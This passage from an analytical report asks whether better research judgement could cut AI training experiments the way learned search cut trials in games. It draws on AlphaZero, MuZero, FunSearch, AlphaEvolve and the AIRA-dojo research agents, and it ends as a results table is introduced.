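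A laboratory usually tries ideas on small models, but an idea that helps a small model may not help a large one. Game programs do not have this problem when they learn from short searches. AlphaZero's successor MuZero trained with Go searches of about a tenth of a second, and its play kept improving as search time increased to a hundred times that.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, calls an improvement scale-dependent if it saves a larger share of the computation when the training run is larger. In an invented example, a new method is only 0.9 times as efficient as the old one at 10¹⁸ operations, but this ratio grows by half with every tenfold increase in computation. At 10²⁴ operations, the new method is 0.9 × 1.5⁶, or about ten, times as efficient as the old one. A laboratory that tested it only at the smaller scale would reject it and miss the tenfold saving.

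The main evidence for such effects comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older kind of network for language, at several small sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. If the trend is extended to the training runs of 2023, the LSTM would need about 350 times as much computation as an early form of the transformer. A small test would have picked the right design but given little idea of how much that design mattered.

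Small runs have also misled researchers about how to use their computation. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues worked out a rule for dividing it between a larger model and more training data, which favoured larger models. Later researchers found that model size and training data should grow together, and that the rule was wrong partly because it was based on models that were too small. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction reduced the computation needed by a factor of 3.7 at the scale of 2023. It would have made little difference at the sizes Kaplan's team tested.

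Epoch AI also cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many improvements look good at small scale and disappoint at large scale. It suggests that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason, or to follow human preferences, would probably have been a waste of time. But Epoch AI is cautious about the transformer result, because that result depends mainly on one study that extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude. Better training data may explain much of the progress that the study attributes to scale.

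There is also good evidence that results from small training runs usually hold at larger scale. When Gundlach and colleagues removed several later improvements from a modern transformer, its performance grew with computation at almost the same rate as before. The advantage of one popular training algorithm over an older one did not depend on scale either. Barnett studied 36 improvements and found that researchers could have developed about half of them with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2. Nine of the 36 required almost no training runs, mostly because they compute the same result faster.

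These findings cover only improvements that became known. Researchers who test on small models first will mostly discover ideas that work on small models, so we can't know from the findings how many other ideas they rejected too early. Barnett also warns that the estimates often leave out later work confirming an idea at large scale, which may take much more computation than the original research.

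Even at a single scale, testing improvements separately may not predict their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the efficiency gains from each improvement and got 21.7, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient. A laboratory must therefore judge whether a gain will persist in a larger model that includes other changes. This judgement may matter more than skill at picking small runs, since the large runs use most of the computation. It is also harder to learn, because few ideas are tested in both small and large runs.

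### Sourbut's account of taste

Oliver Sourbut argues that even the best reasoner can't skip exploration, and names three factors that determine progress in research. Throughput is how many experiments a laboratory runs. Modelling efficiency is how much it learns from each one. Exploration quality is how informative its chosen experiments are, which depends on taste and planning. A laboratory can improve any of these without the others, so if it needs fewer experiments per finding, that does not show it chose them better. It may have learned more from each result.

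Sourbut's account of taste includes both proposing informative experiments and recognising them, which Sourbut compares to the skills of a chef and a food critic. More thinking can partly make up for weak taste, but Sourbut tentatively expects the benefit of extra thought to fall sharply until new results arrive.

Taste also loses value as a field advances, because new problems resemble the old ones less and less. Sourbut therefore treats it as a kind of capital that wears out, and thinks it can wear out very quickly in AI. An AI system that absorbed every textbook and expert interview would get a boost, but it would fade unless the system kept learning from new experiments. Chess judgement doesn't wear out this way, so a value network trained in 2017 evaluates a position as accurately today as it did then.

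Sourbut allows one case that looks a bit like skipping experiments. Someone with a perfect simulation of a field can run the experiments inside it, and an imperfect simulation gives some of the same benefit.

In a game with three hours of thinking time, AlphaZero examines about 650 million positions but plays only a few dozen moves. All the other moves take place inside a perfect simulation. AlphaZero searches about a thousandth as many positions as Stockfish, but this saves simulated trials, whereas researchers want to run fewer real experiments. Machine learning also has an exact simulator, because a training run is itself a computer program, but using it means running the whole experiment, and researchers lack one that takes much less compute.

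### Learning without the rules

MuZero shows that a program can build its own simulator. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the rules inside AlphaZero's search with three trained functions:

1. The first turns the current position into a list of numbers called a hidden state.
2. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
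3. The third takes a hidden state and predicts which moves are promising and how the game will end.

MuZero searches through hidden states much as AlphaZero searches through positions. It is trained to predict, up to five moves ahead, the rewards and results that followed and the moves that came out best in its search. The hidden states don't have to describe the board, as long as they lead to accurate predictions. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. It also set a new record across 57 Atari video games, for which it had no rules to search with.

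MuZero still needed the real game to supply the legal moves in the current position, the result of each move it played, and the winner. It also needed 20 billion frames of play for each Atari game, or more than ten years at normal speed. A second version used only 200 million frames per game by searching its old games again with its latest network and learning from the improved choices. Its median score was 731% of a human tester's, compared with 2,041% for the full version. A laboratory could likewise reanalyse old experiments with better judgement, but it would probably learn less than from new ones.

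EfficientZero, the program that Ye and colleagues built from MuZero, learned each Atari game from only two hours of play. It had three main changes:

- It compared each predicted hidden state with the one computed from the next real screen. This gave it hundreds of numbers to learn from at each step, where the reward gave only one.
- It predicted the total reward over several steps, because it is easier to foresee that a player will miss the ball than to say exactly when.
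- It used its current model to correct the lessons from old games, which it had played with weaker judgement.

EfficientZero's average score was nearly twice a human tester's, and its median was slightly above human level. DQN, an earlier DeepMind program, performed similarly but used 500 times as much play. This result is a better parallel for research than AlphaZero's match against Stockfish because it measures a reduction in real trials. It also shows that a program can reduce trials through what Sourbut calls modelling efficiency, learning more from each trial, rather than through better selection.

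But two hours of Atari still involves about 100,000 decisions, each followed by an exact observation of the result. The game restarts for free and its rules never change. No laboratory could do 100,000 large training runs to learn how to choose the next one.

A learned simulator is also least reliable in unfamiliar cases, which are where a researcher would need it most. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained dozens of MuZero programs on three simple control tasks and video games, then tested how well the learned models predicted the results of different ways of playing. The predictions became less accurate as the play moved further from what the program had done in training, which limited how much MuZero could improve by planning. Its policy network reduced the problem by steering the search towards familiar moves, where the model was more accurate.

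A language model that predicts the results of experiments would be a learned simulator of this kind. It could save many runs on small variations of known methods, because it would have plenty of similar results to learn from. For an unfamiliar method, a prediction of poor results might mean either that the idea is bad or that the training data contained nothing like it, and a laboratory would have to run the experiment to find out which.

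## Why savings multiply with depth in a game tree and when they would in research

A game program saves effort at every move it looks ahead, and these savings multiply. If one program considers b moves at each of d steps and another considers only b′, the saving factor is

(b/b′)ᵈ

Halving the number of moves considered at each of ten steps cuts the number of sequences to search by a factor of 1,024. Dropping only a quarter of the moves cuts it by a factor of about 18 after ten steps and almost 1,000 after 24. Real programs don't keep a fixed number of moves, but this illustrates how modestly better judgement at each move can produce a thousandfold saving. Experiments offer savings of this kind only if a finding needs several right choices in a row and researchers get little sign of progress along the way.

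The same multiplication appears in a proven limit for Levin tree search, a method for solving puzzles that *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (2018) introduced. The search looks first at short paths that its policy considers likely. As Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2024), in *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, state the result, the search visits at most

1 + d/π

positions before it finds a solution at depth d. Here π is the product of the probabilities that the policy gave to the steps leading there. If a solution takes ten steps and the policy gives each right step a probability of 10%, the limit is about 100 billion positions. At 50% per step, it is 10,241. A fivefold improvement at each step has lowered the limit almost ten-millionfold.

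### Experiments that stand alone

If experiments do not build on one another and a share p of them would succeed, the saving cannot exceed a factor of 1/p. When one idea in twenty works, for example, the limit is twentyfold. Even oracle selection, in which an idealised selector knows every result in advance, needs one run per success. Savings do not multiply here because each success is a search only one step deep.

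In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, let an AI agent experiment for two days with the training of a small language model. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, a hit rate of about 3%. A perfect selector could have found the same 20 in 20 runs, a 35-fold saving. The comparison is with the agent's own choices, which already drew on earlier results, rather than with random choices. A real selector would also have needed whatever information the agent gained from the 680 failures.

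Other projects leave much less to save. Ji and Ding (2026), in *Rehearse*, examined public logs of an AI system that improves machine-learning code. In its first two rounds, 70% of the changes helped, so perfect selection would have cut the number of experiments by at most a factor of 1.4. From the sixth round on, 43% helped, which raises the limit to 2.3.

The possible saving grows as improvements become rarer. *Beyond Foundation Models* (2026), a paper on choosing training settings, analyses the case where candidates from a fixed pool come up in random order and only a new best counts as a success. The hundredth candidate has a 1 in 100 chance of being the best so far. A pool of 1,000 produces only seven or eight new bests on average, counting the first candidate.

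A researcher who needs the best of 1,000 candidates has to test them all, while a perfect selector would test only one. The saving is therefore a thousandfold even when the experiments are independent. If any of the top ten would be good enough, and the researcher could recognise one, random testing would find one after about 91 runs on average, and the saving would fall to about 91-fold.

### Findings that take several steps

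Suppose a finding needs four right choices in a row, and one option in ten is right at each step. A random sequence of choices then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. If researchers learn nothing until all four choices are in place, they need 10,000 sequences on average, or 40,000 runs if each sequence takes four. If they can tell after each step whether the choice was right, they can settle each choice before starting on the next, and they need about ten runs per step, or 40 altogether.

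In general, a finding with k steps takes (1/p)ᵏ sequences without feedback and k/p runs with it. The table converts everything to runs.

| How researchers choose | Runs if they learn nothing until the end | Runs with feedback after every step |
|---|---|---|
| At random, 1 in 10 right | 40,000 | 40 |
| Better judgement, 1 in 5 right | 2,500 | 20 |
| Perfect judgement | 4 | 4 |

Doubling the hit rate cuts the work by a factor of 16 without feedback, but only by a factor of 2 with it. Perfect judgement cuts it by a factor of 10,000 without feedback and 10 with it. Feedback alone, with choices still random, cuts the work by a factor of 1,000, so it removes most of the work that judgement could have saved.

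*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) makes the point with a safe that has ten dials of 100 settings each. A burglar who tries combinations blindly needs, on average, fifty billion billion attempts. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to 500. A burglar who already knew the combination would only have to set the ten dials, so perfect knowledge would reduce the work by just a factor of 50 compared with listening for clicks.

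Simon warned that the example of the safe may exaggerate the saving, because every arrangement in it is equally likely. The dials also work independently, so the burglar never has to return to one that has clicked. Changes to a training method are less independent. Gundlach and colleagues found that the combined gain from several improvements fell well short of the product of their separate gains.

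Even unreliable signs of progress can greatly shorten a search. Orseau and colleagues extended Levin tree search so that it can restart from promising positions along the way. In the best case, q such positions reduce a search of T steps to on the order of q·T^(1/q) steps. For T = 10,000 and q = 4, this gives 40, as in the example above.

They also describe a tree 100 levels deep in which every position has two branches. Halfway down, 1,000 positions carry a clue, and the solution lies below one of them. The other 999 clues are misleading, yet searching below every clue takes over 500 billion times fewer steps than searching the whole tree, because the clues rule out nearly all of the roughly million billion positions at that level. Pilot experiments, which are small runs used to guess the results of larger ones, could likewise be worth running even if most of the ideas they favour turn out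 to be wrong.

### Which case resembles research

The rules of chess give no result until the game ends, so a chess program has to judge its own progress before then. AlphaZero's value network does this at every position it evaluates. Machine-learning researchers can often measure their progress by training a model after each change and seeing whether it improved. They have therefore already made part of the saving that learned evaluation brought to games.

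Automated research mostly works this way too. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), the agent tests one hypothesis at a time. It adds the change to the baseline if the model improves and undoes it otherwise. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes 1,197 trials in which agents read earlier measurements and failures before proposing another trial. In one case, a change had improved the score but broken the rules for the finished model, and the agents revised it to comply.

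Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, measured the value of feedback directly. OpenAI's GPT-5 proposed 240 changes to the training of a small language model. It found a much better change when it saw the results of each batch of 80 before proposing the next than when it proposed all 240 without seeing any results.

In some research, getting one part right produces no visible improvement, because several things must be right at once. A good idea tested with unsuitable hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model) can look like a bad one. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tried random settings on language models of several sizes. With 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

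Suppose that one idea in ten is good and a researcher picks both the idea and the settings at random. A good idea with good settings then comes up once in about 127 runs at the smaller size and once in 36 at the larger. In this case, the savings from judging ideas better multiply with the savings from judging settings better. But this search is only two steps deep, and researchers can avoid part of the problem by tuning the settings for each idea separately.

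Savings would multiply only over a longer chain of steps in which partial success looks like failure. For example, a new kind of network might perform worse than the old kind until its designers had changed the training algorithm, the data and the hardware code to suit it. An AI system that could recognise such a network as promising before measurements showed it would be doing what AlphaZero's value network does. This possibility best supports the bold reading of the argument, in which the number of experiments falls by a factor like the one in chess. But it applies to findings that researchers now rarely reach, not to the ordinary improvements that make up most of the record.

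Even in a staged search, the hardest step can take up most of the search time. *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2026) gives a limit on search time that depends on the most difficult subtask and the share of effort it receives. If three steps each have a hit rate of one in two and a fourth has one in a hundred, a random search with feedback takes 106 runs. Perfect judgement on the three easy steps would only reduce this to 103. An AI system that chose well among familiar options but badly among unfamiliar ones would therefore save very little if the hardest step involved unfamiliar options.

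### The cost of confirming results at scale

Once a small experiment succeeds, someone still has to find out whether the result holds for a large model. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) points out that small runs alone cannot settle this. Let v be the share of experimental computation that a laboratory now spends on confirmation, and let s be the saving factor in the rest. If better selection leaves confirmation unchanged, the total saving is

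1 / (v + (1 − v)/s)

This has the same form as Amdahl's law, which gives the limit on how much faster a program can run when only part of it speeds up.

| Share spent on confirmation | s = 3 | s = 10 | s = 1,000 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 30% | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

If confirmation takes 30% of the total, a tenfold saving in the other experiments reduces the total by a factor of 2.7. A thousandfold saving, as in chess, would reduce it by a factor of only 3.3.

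AI companies do not publish v, but *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates a related figure, the share of research computing budgets spent on the final training of released models. This share was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax in roughly the following year. It does not show how much the companies spend on confirmation, because the rest of the budget covers experiments at all scales, synthetic data and unreleased models. But a company that still wants to train its models cannot save on the final runs by choosing experiments better. If those runs were the only fixed cost, better selection could reduce the total budget by at most a factor of about 10 at OpenAI and 4.4 at MiniMax.

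Confirmation can take less compute, though. A laboratory can confirm several ideas together, as Karpathy did when he applied all 20 of his agent's improvements to a larger model and training became 11% faster. Such a test does not show which of the 20 still helped. Better judgement also screens out some ideas that would pass the small test but fail the large one. If half of the ideas a laboratory now promotes fail at scale, a selector that predicted these failures would halve the compute needed for confirmation.

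The largest reduction would come from replacing large runs with smaller ones. When the training data grow in proportion to the model, computation grows with the square of the model's size. Lourie and colleagues calculated that one run with a billion parameters takes as much computation as 64 runs with 134 million, or 65,536 runs with 4 million. Other researchers had concluded that results from such small models were unreliable, but Lourie and colleagues found that the main cause of the unreliability was poor tuning. When they tried 4 or 16 settings for each model size, they could not see the regular relation between size and performance, but with 256 settings it was accurate.

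They tested the approach on whether a transformer should normalise its internal numbers before or after each main block, a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle. Their small models favoured normalising before the block, which is the accepted answer. From the run counts they give, the whole study used about as much computation as 4.6 runs of a billion-parameter model. Although the study was designed around small models, about 86% of this computation went to the largest models, which they used to check the trend found in the smaller ones. Better guesses about the settings could have cut many of those runs too.

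The fitted trends agreed near the sizes tested but diverged further out, and in one version of the analysis the losing design would have won at larger sizes. Lourie and colleagues restrict the method to changes in the model, because it relies on a link between prediction error and ability, and changing the training data breaks that link.

For changes in data, *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) proposes a different remedy, which is to train the small models with much lower learning rates. At standard rates, small models ranked collections of training data only roughly as large models did, with a rank correlation below 0.75, where 1 means the same order. The lower rates raised the correlation above 0.92.

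If confirmation needs c times fewer resources, the total saving is a factor of 1/(v/c + (1 − v)/s). With v = 0.3 and s = 10, cutting the resources for confirmation to a third raises the total saving from 2.7 to 5.9, while making selection three times better raises it only to 3.1. A laboratory that already chooses its small experiments well therefore gains more from learning to predict what will hold at scale.

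### Ideas missing from the pool

The limit of 1/p assumes a fixed pool of ideas, each tested in its own run. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023) make similar assumptions in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, an economic model of research. A predictor ranks all possible designs, and the laboratory tests them in that order until one works or the remaining chances no longer justify the cost of testing. They thought a fixed set of designs suited the AI tools of the time, which searched spaces such as possible molecules. AI closer to human intelligence might call for a model in which it combines ideas.

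A chess program can list every legal move, so the best move is always on its list. A researcher's list of ideas may not include the best one, in which case choosing better from the list won't find it, but generating better ideas might.

Raising the hit rate doesn't remove the limit on savings, because each success still takes at least one run. At Karpathy's rate of 35 runs per success, a better generator that doubled the hit rate would reduce random choice to 17.5 runs per success, and perfect selection could reduce that by at most a further factor of 17.5. The combined saving would be at most a factor of 35, the same as for perfect selection alone.

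Savings can be larger if the generator proposes ideas that each achieve more. If each success were worth five of the old ones, the same total improvement would take up to 175 times fewer runs. Testing several ideas in one run also gets around the limit. If a selector had predicted with certainty that all 20 of the agent's improvements would work together, it could have tested them in one run instead of 700. The saving has no upper limit for a finding that was not in the old pool, since no number of runs on that pool would have produced it.

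Karpathy's project also shows that a wider pool of ideas can help, though in this case a person pointed the agent to it. In a comment on the forum Hacker News, posted as karpathy, he describes telling the agent to look for ideas in another project that speeds up the same kind of training. Training time fell from 1.8 to 1.65 hours, partly because the agent adopted changes to the network's design as well as tuning its settings.

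Because researchers have no complete list of possible experiments, the possible saving is larger in principle but harder to achieve. AlphaZero's results don't indicate how much larger, because AlphaZero only had to choose among the legal moves defined by the rules of each game.

The direct evidence suggests AI is still weak at this part of research. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), reviewers who did not know each proposal's source rated AI proposals 20 points below published papers on expected success, but only 4 points below on presentation. Giving AI more context did not bring its ideas closer to those human researchers pursue. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) likewise contrast strong tools for designing things, such as DeepMind's protein program AlphaFold, with subtler ones for generating questions.

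Training a generator on the results of its own ideas can even narrow the range of ideas it proposes. When Si and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-30B, an open language model, for ideas that worked, the average result improved but the best result did not. At the start, 51 of the 128 ideas in a batch were versions of two simple changes, and by the end 119 were, because the model had learned to propose ideas that reliably worked.

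## Program search and architecture search with automatic scoring

Some research problems resemble games because a computer can score every attempt, whether it is a program, a mathematical construction or a neural network design. Systems that use language models to propose programs used about two million attempts for one result in 2023 and 150 for another in 2025. Better proposals explain part of this fall. Different tasks, expert hints and better starting points explain much of the rest. Total cost fell far less than the number of attempts.

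### Algorithm design as a game

DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) used AlphaZero's method to look for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications. The textbook method for two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, takes 49. A three-dimensional table of numbers, called a tensor, describes the task. AlphaTensor's game starts with this table, and on each move the player subtracts a simple part that corresponds to one multiplication. The game ends when every entry is zero, so a shorter game gives a method with fewer multiplications.

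A move in the 4 × 4 game consists of 48 numbers, so if each can take five values, there are 5⁴⁸, or about 4 × 10³³, possible moves. AlphaZero's network gives every legal move a probability, but AlphaTensor's could only propose a sample of moves for the search to consider. The network also estimated how many more moves remained from a given position. For extra training examples, the team added simple parts together at random to make tables with known solutions, which took almost no computation.

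AlphaTensor found a method with 47 multiplications, but it works only in arithmetic where the only numbers are 0 and 1. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepMind's later coding agent found a method with 48 that works for complex numbers, the first improvement on Strassen's method in that setting in 56 years.

AlphaDev (2023) treated writing short sorting routines as a game in which each move adds one processor instruction. A program scored well if it sorted test inputs correctly and was short or fast. AlphaDev sorted three numbers with 17 instructions instead of 18 and five numbers with 42 instead of 46, and the maintainers of a widely used C++ library adopted its routines. DeepMind also tried a search that changed programs at random. When this search started from a nearly optimal program, it needed less computation than AlphaDev, although it examined up to 31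 trillion programs and AlphaDev at most 12 million. As in chess, the learned program examined far fewer candidates but did not use less computation.

### From millions of candidates to 150

FunSearch (Google DeepMind, 2023) searches for functions written in computer code. A language model reads two earlier programs that scored well and writes a new one, which the system runs and stores with its score. Like AlphaZero's policy network, the language model proposes promising candidates. FunSearch has no counterpart to AlphaZero's value network, so it has to run each program to find out how good the program is.

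AlphaEvolve (2025) works similarly but uses stronger language models, longer programs and more detailed feedback. It also tests new programs on small or easy cases first and drops those that do poorly, much as a laboratory uses pilot experiments. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025), from Sakana AI, adds several ways to avoid wasted trials. For example, it rejects a new program before running it if it is nearly identical to an earlier one.

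| System | Task | Candidates | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | Find a large set of vectors with a special property | About 2 million | $800–1,400 |
| AlphaEvolve | Various problems in mathematics and engineering | Thousands | Up to about 100 computing hours per candidate |
| ShinkaEvolve | Pack 26 circles into a square | 150 | About $12 |
| ShinkaEvolve | Improve part of a training method | 30 | 30 small pretraining runs |

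The FunSearch figures come from *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). Novikov and colleagues contrast the millions of samples FunSearch uses with the thousands AlphaEvolve uses, but they are describing typical use rather than a test of both systems on the same problem.

FunSearch tried about 13,000 times as many candidates on its vector problem as ShinkaEvolve did on its circle-packing problem, but cost only about a hundred times as much. Each ShinkaEvolve candidate cost about eight cents, more than a hundred times as much as a FunSearch candidate. The comparison is loose because FunSearch's cost includes the machines that ran the programs, while ShinkaEvolve's is mainly the price of using language models.

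FunSearch ran two million programs on 160 evaluators over two days, which is 7,680 hours in total, or about 14 seconds per program. On many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve gives each program a fixed time such as 1,000 seconds. If it tries 5,000 programs, that takes about 1,400 hours. FunSearch therefore ran 400 times as many programs but used only 5.5 times as many hours. At 100 hours per program, AlphaEvolve's 5,000 programs would take 65 times as many hours as FunSearch's two million. DeepMind could run such long evaluations only because AlphaEvolve needed fewer of them, so it used part of the time saved to take on harder problems.

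The counts for single runs also leave out failed runs. Only two of five FunSearch runs found the complete set of vectors, so each success took about five million programs on average. On another problem, finding large "cap sets" in eight dimensions, only four of 140 runs reached the new record.

ShinkaEvolve's last task is the closest to ordinary machine-learning research. Some language models contain many small networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token (a word or piece of a word). ShinkaEvolve searched for a better way to spread the work evenly among the experts. Testing each candidate meant training a model with 82 million active parameters on about two billion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, the 30 runs took about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, nearly as many as the experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took. The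 best candidate kept its advantage in a model about five times larger. But the search started from a formula that leading open models already used, and Lange and colleagues did not measure how many runs a human researcher would have needed.

### Better proposals, easier tasks and expert hints

FunSearch provides the clearest evidence that language models reduce the number of trials needed, because DeepMind also ran the search with random program changes in place of the model, keeping the task and scoring the same. After more than 50 million programs, every random run was still at least 240 vectors short of the full set of 3,003. The language model reached the full set in two of five runs after roughly two million programs, so it reduced the number of programs needed by a factor of at least 20, and probably far more. However, random changes are a weak baseline because no researcher works that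 way.

Stronger language models also helped AlphaEvolve. When Novikov and colleagues gave it only a small model, it got worse results with the same amount of computation. Its results were also worse when it always started from the original program instead of building on earlier successes.

The circle-packing result depends much more on what people told the system. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, print ShinkaEvolve's standard instructions for the task. The instructions give the best known result, recommend circles of different sizes with some placed at the corners, and suggest optimising the radii with SciPy, a standard library of numerical methods. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with these hints, but in only one of three with a bare description of the problem.

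The SciPy hint may have mattered most. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) describes two kinds of program that language models write for this problem, one that places the circles in fixed rows and one that uses SciPy to adjust their positions and sizes. Every run that came within 1% of AlphaEvolve's result depended on a program of the second kind. One run produced such a program in generation 13, while another produced only fixed layouts for its first 437 generations. A well-timed suggestion can therefore save hundreds of trials, which supports the argument that better judgement could cut experiments, but in ShinkaEvolve's case people supplied the suggestion.

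According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), AlphaEvolve allows no overlap between circles when scoring a packing, while ShinkaEvolve allows overlaps of up to one ten-millionth. This difference is too small to explain ShinkaEvolve's lead of 0.00012, because shrinking each of the 26 radii by that amount would reduce their sum by only about 0.000003.

Gideoni and colleagues then tested whether the elaborate search methods were necessary. They took nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems and gave every method a $20 budget, the same family of language models and the same plain instructions. The simplest method, which asks for many programs independently and keeps the best, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. A second method shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, regardless of score. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems and AlphaEvolve's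 published results on four. The team ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so the exact counts could easily change. Still, the second method packed circles slightly better than AlphaEvolve did, even though it ignores scores when choosing which programs to build on. This suggests that the low number of trials is due more to the task and the language model than to clever selection.

Changing the problem itself helped even more. On one of the nine problems, a mathematical inequality where lower is better, AlphaEvolve had improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Before any search began, Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions. All three methods then reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

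Systems from 2026 reduce resources other than the number of candidates tested, so their results don't extend the series from two million to 150. *TurboEvolve* (2026) compares a new system with OpenEvolve, an open-source program modelled on AlphaEvolve, when both test the same number of programs. The new system's language-model fees were 71% lower (a factor of about 3.5), and its final scores were better in 13 of 16 comparisons.

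*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports setting ten new records for $28 on Packomania, a website that collects the best known packings. Its system is a single script that makes one request to a language model at a time and keeps no database of earlier programs. But its search began with a program that already used numerical optimisation, which one run in the earlier study had missed for 437 generations. *EvoAlloc* (2026) is closer to experiment selection, because an AI agent decides whether to evaluate each proposed program fully. In circle packing, the agent's only alternative is to discard the program.

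### Predicting the score of a model design

Researchers were trying to save training runs in this way before language models could write useful programs. Automated architecture search looks for good designs for neural networks, and it is expensive because testing a design means training it. A performance predictor estimates the result beforehand:

1. The researchers train a few hundred designs chosen at random and record how accurate each one is.
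2. They train a predictor on these results. It learns to estimate accuracy from a description of a design's layers and connections.
3. The predictor ranks thousands of designs that nobody has trained.
4. The researchers train only the designs at the top of the ranking and keep the one that measures best.

The predictor serves the same purpose as a value network. Because the researchers still train the designs it ranks highest, it only has to place a good design among them.

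*Progressive Neural Architecture Search* (2017), by Liu and colleagues, used a predictor to guide a search from simple designs to complex ones. It trained as few as a fifth as many models as an earlier method based on reinforcement learning, and used about an eighth of the computation. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), by Wen and colleagues, followed the four steps above and needed less than a twentieth as many trained models as regularized evolution, a method that repeatedly makes small changes to good designs. That comparison used a published table of about 423,000 small image classifiers that other researchers had already trained. With a fixed pool like this, a predictor can save no more training than perfect selection would.

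Learned priors do a similar job for training settings such as the learning rate. In Bayesian optimisation, a program estimates how well each untested setting would work and how uncertain that estimate is. It tries a setting that looks good or might turn out to be good, updates its estimates, and repeats. The standard method starts each new task with a general guess, called a prior, about how scores vary. HyperBO, which Wang and colleagues at Google introduced in 2021, learns the prior from earlier tuning on other tasks. On average, it needed at most a third as many trials as the best competing methods to find good settings.

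That factor leaves out the earlier tuning, for which Wang and colleagues trained tens of thousands of models. A company could use logs it already has.

These factors of 3 to 20 are several years old and come mostly from small models. They also depend on how well the researchers tuned the baseline, since a badly tuned baseline needs more trials and makes any new method look better.

### What the search rule adds in AIRA-dojo

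The game programs combine good proposals with a careful rule for deciding where to search next. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, tested the proposals and the search rule separately for machine-learning work. Their system, AIRA-dojo, runs AI agents on 22 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset. Each candidate solution is a program that trains a model, so running one is a small experiment. An agent succeeds if its final entry would have won a medal.

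The search rule picks the candidate to work on next. A greedy rule always picks the best one so far, an evolutionary rule picks at random but favours good ones, and Monte Carlo tree search favours good ones but also returns to those it has rarely tried. The operators are the language model's instructions for drafting a program, fixing errors, improving a program or combining two programs.

Neither tree search nor evolution clearly improved on the greedy rule when used with the operators of AIDE, an earlier greedy agent. The team then wrote new operators and kept the greedy rule, and the share of medals rose from 39.8% to 45.5%. The new operators prompt the model for simple solutions first, then more complex ones. When the model tries to improve a program, the only earlier attempts included are those to improve that same program, so that it will try something different. The operators also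 prompt the model to reason at greater length, and it wrote about twice as much text as before. Replacing the greedy rule with tree search then raised the share only to about 47%.

AIRA-dojo's tree search lacks two parts that make AlphaZero's so effective, a prior in the formula for choosing a branch and a value network. It learns a candidate's value only by running it, though later work has added preference models that compare candidates before the agent runs them. The search also makes few choices, with few results to guide them. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, estimate that an agent with one graphics processor can test only 1 to 20 candidates a day on demanding tasks.

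*FML-bench* (2026) compared six research agents and found much the same. The simplest agent, which keeps a change only if it improves the score, performed about as well overall as one that uses tree search. Both did much better than the other four, some of which had more complicated strategies.

### How noisy scores mislead the search

An agent in AIRA-dojo can't see the test data that decide the medals, so it judges its candidates on separate validation data. The best validation score reflects both the candidate's quality and luck. Toledo and colleagues measured how much this hurt the agents' results by letting them use the true test scores throughout. The share of medals rose by 9.4 percentage points for tree search, 12.4 for evolution and 15 for the greedy rule with the new operators.

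They then let agents search with validation scores as usual and used the test scores only to pick the final entry. This recovered the whole loss for tree search and evolution, so these searches had found good candidates but not selected them. It recovered more than 60% of the loss for the greedy rule. The rest probably arose during the search, because a greedy agent keeps building on a candidate that scored well by luck.

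In 90-hour runs, the agents' validation scores kept rising while their medal rates eventually fell. Toledo and colleagues blamed overfitting, meaning the agents had adapted their programs too closely to the validation data. *AIRA2*, by much of the same team, revised this explanation. In the earlier system, agents split the data and calculated the scores themselves, so two candidates might be scored on different data. An error in the scoring code could also give a useless program a perfect score, and the search would then build on that program. In the new system, a separate program scored every candidate on the same hidden data, and scores no longer fell during long runs.

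The table shows the average share of human competitors that each version beat across 30 Kaggle competitions, using eight graphics processors. Most standard errors are between three and four percentage points.

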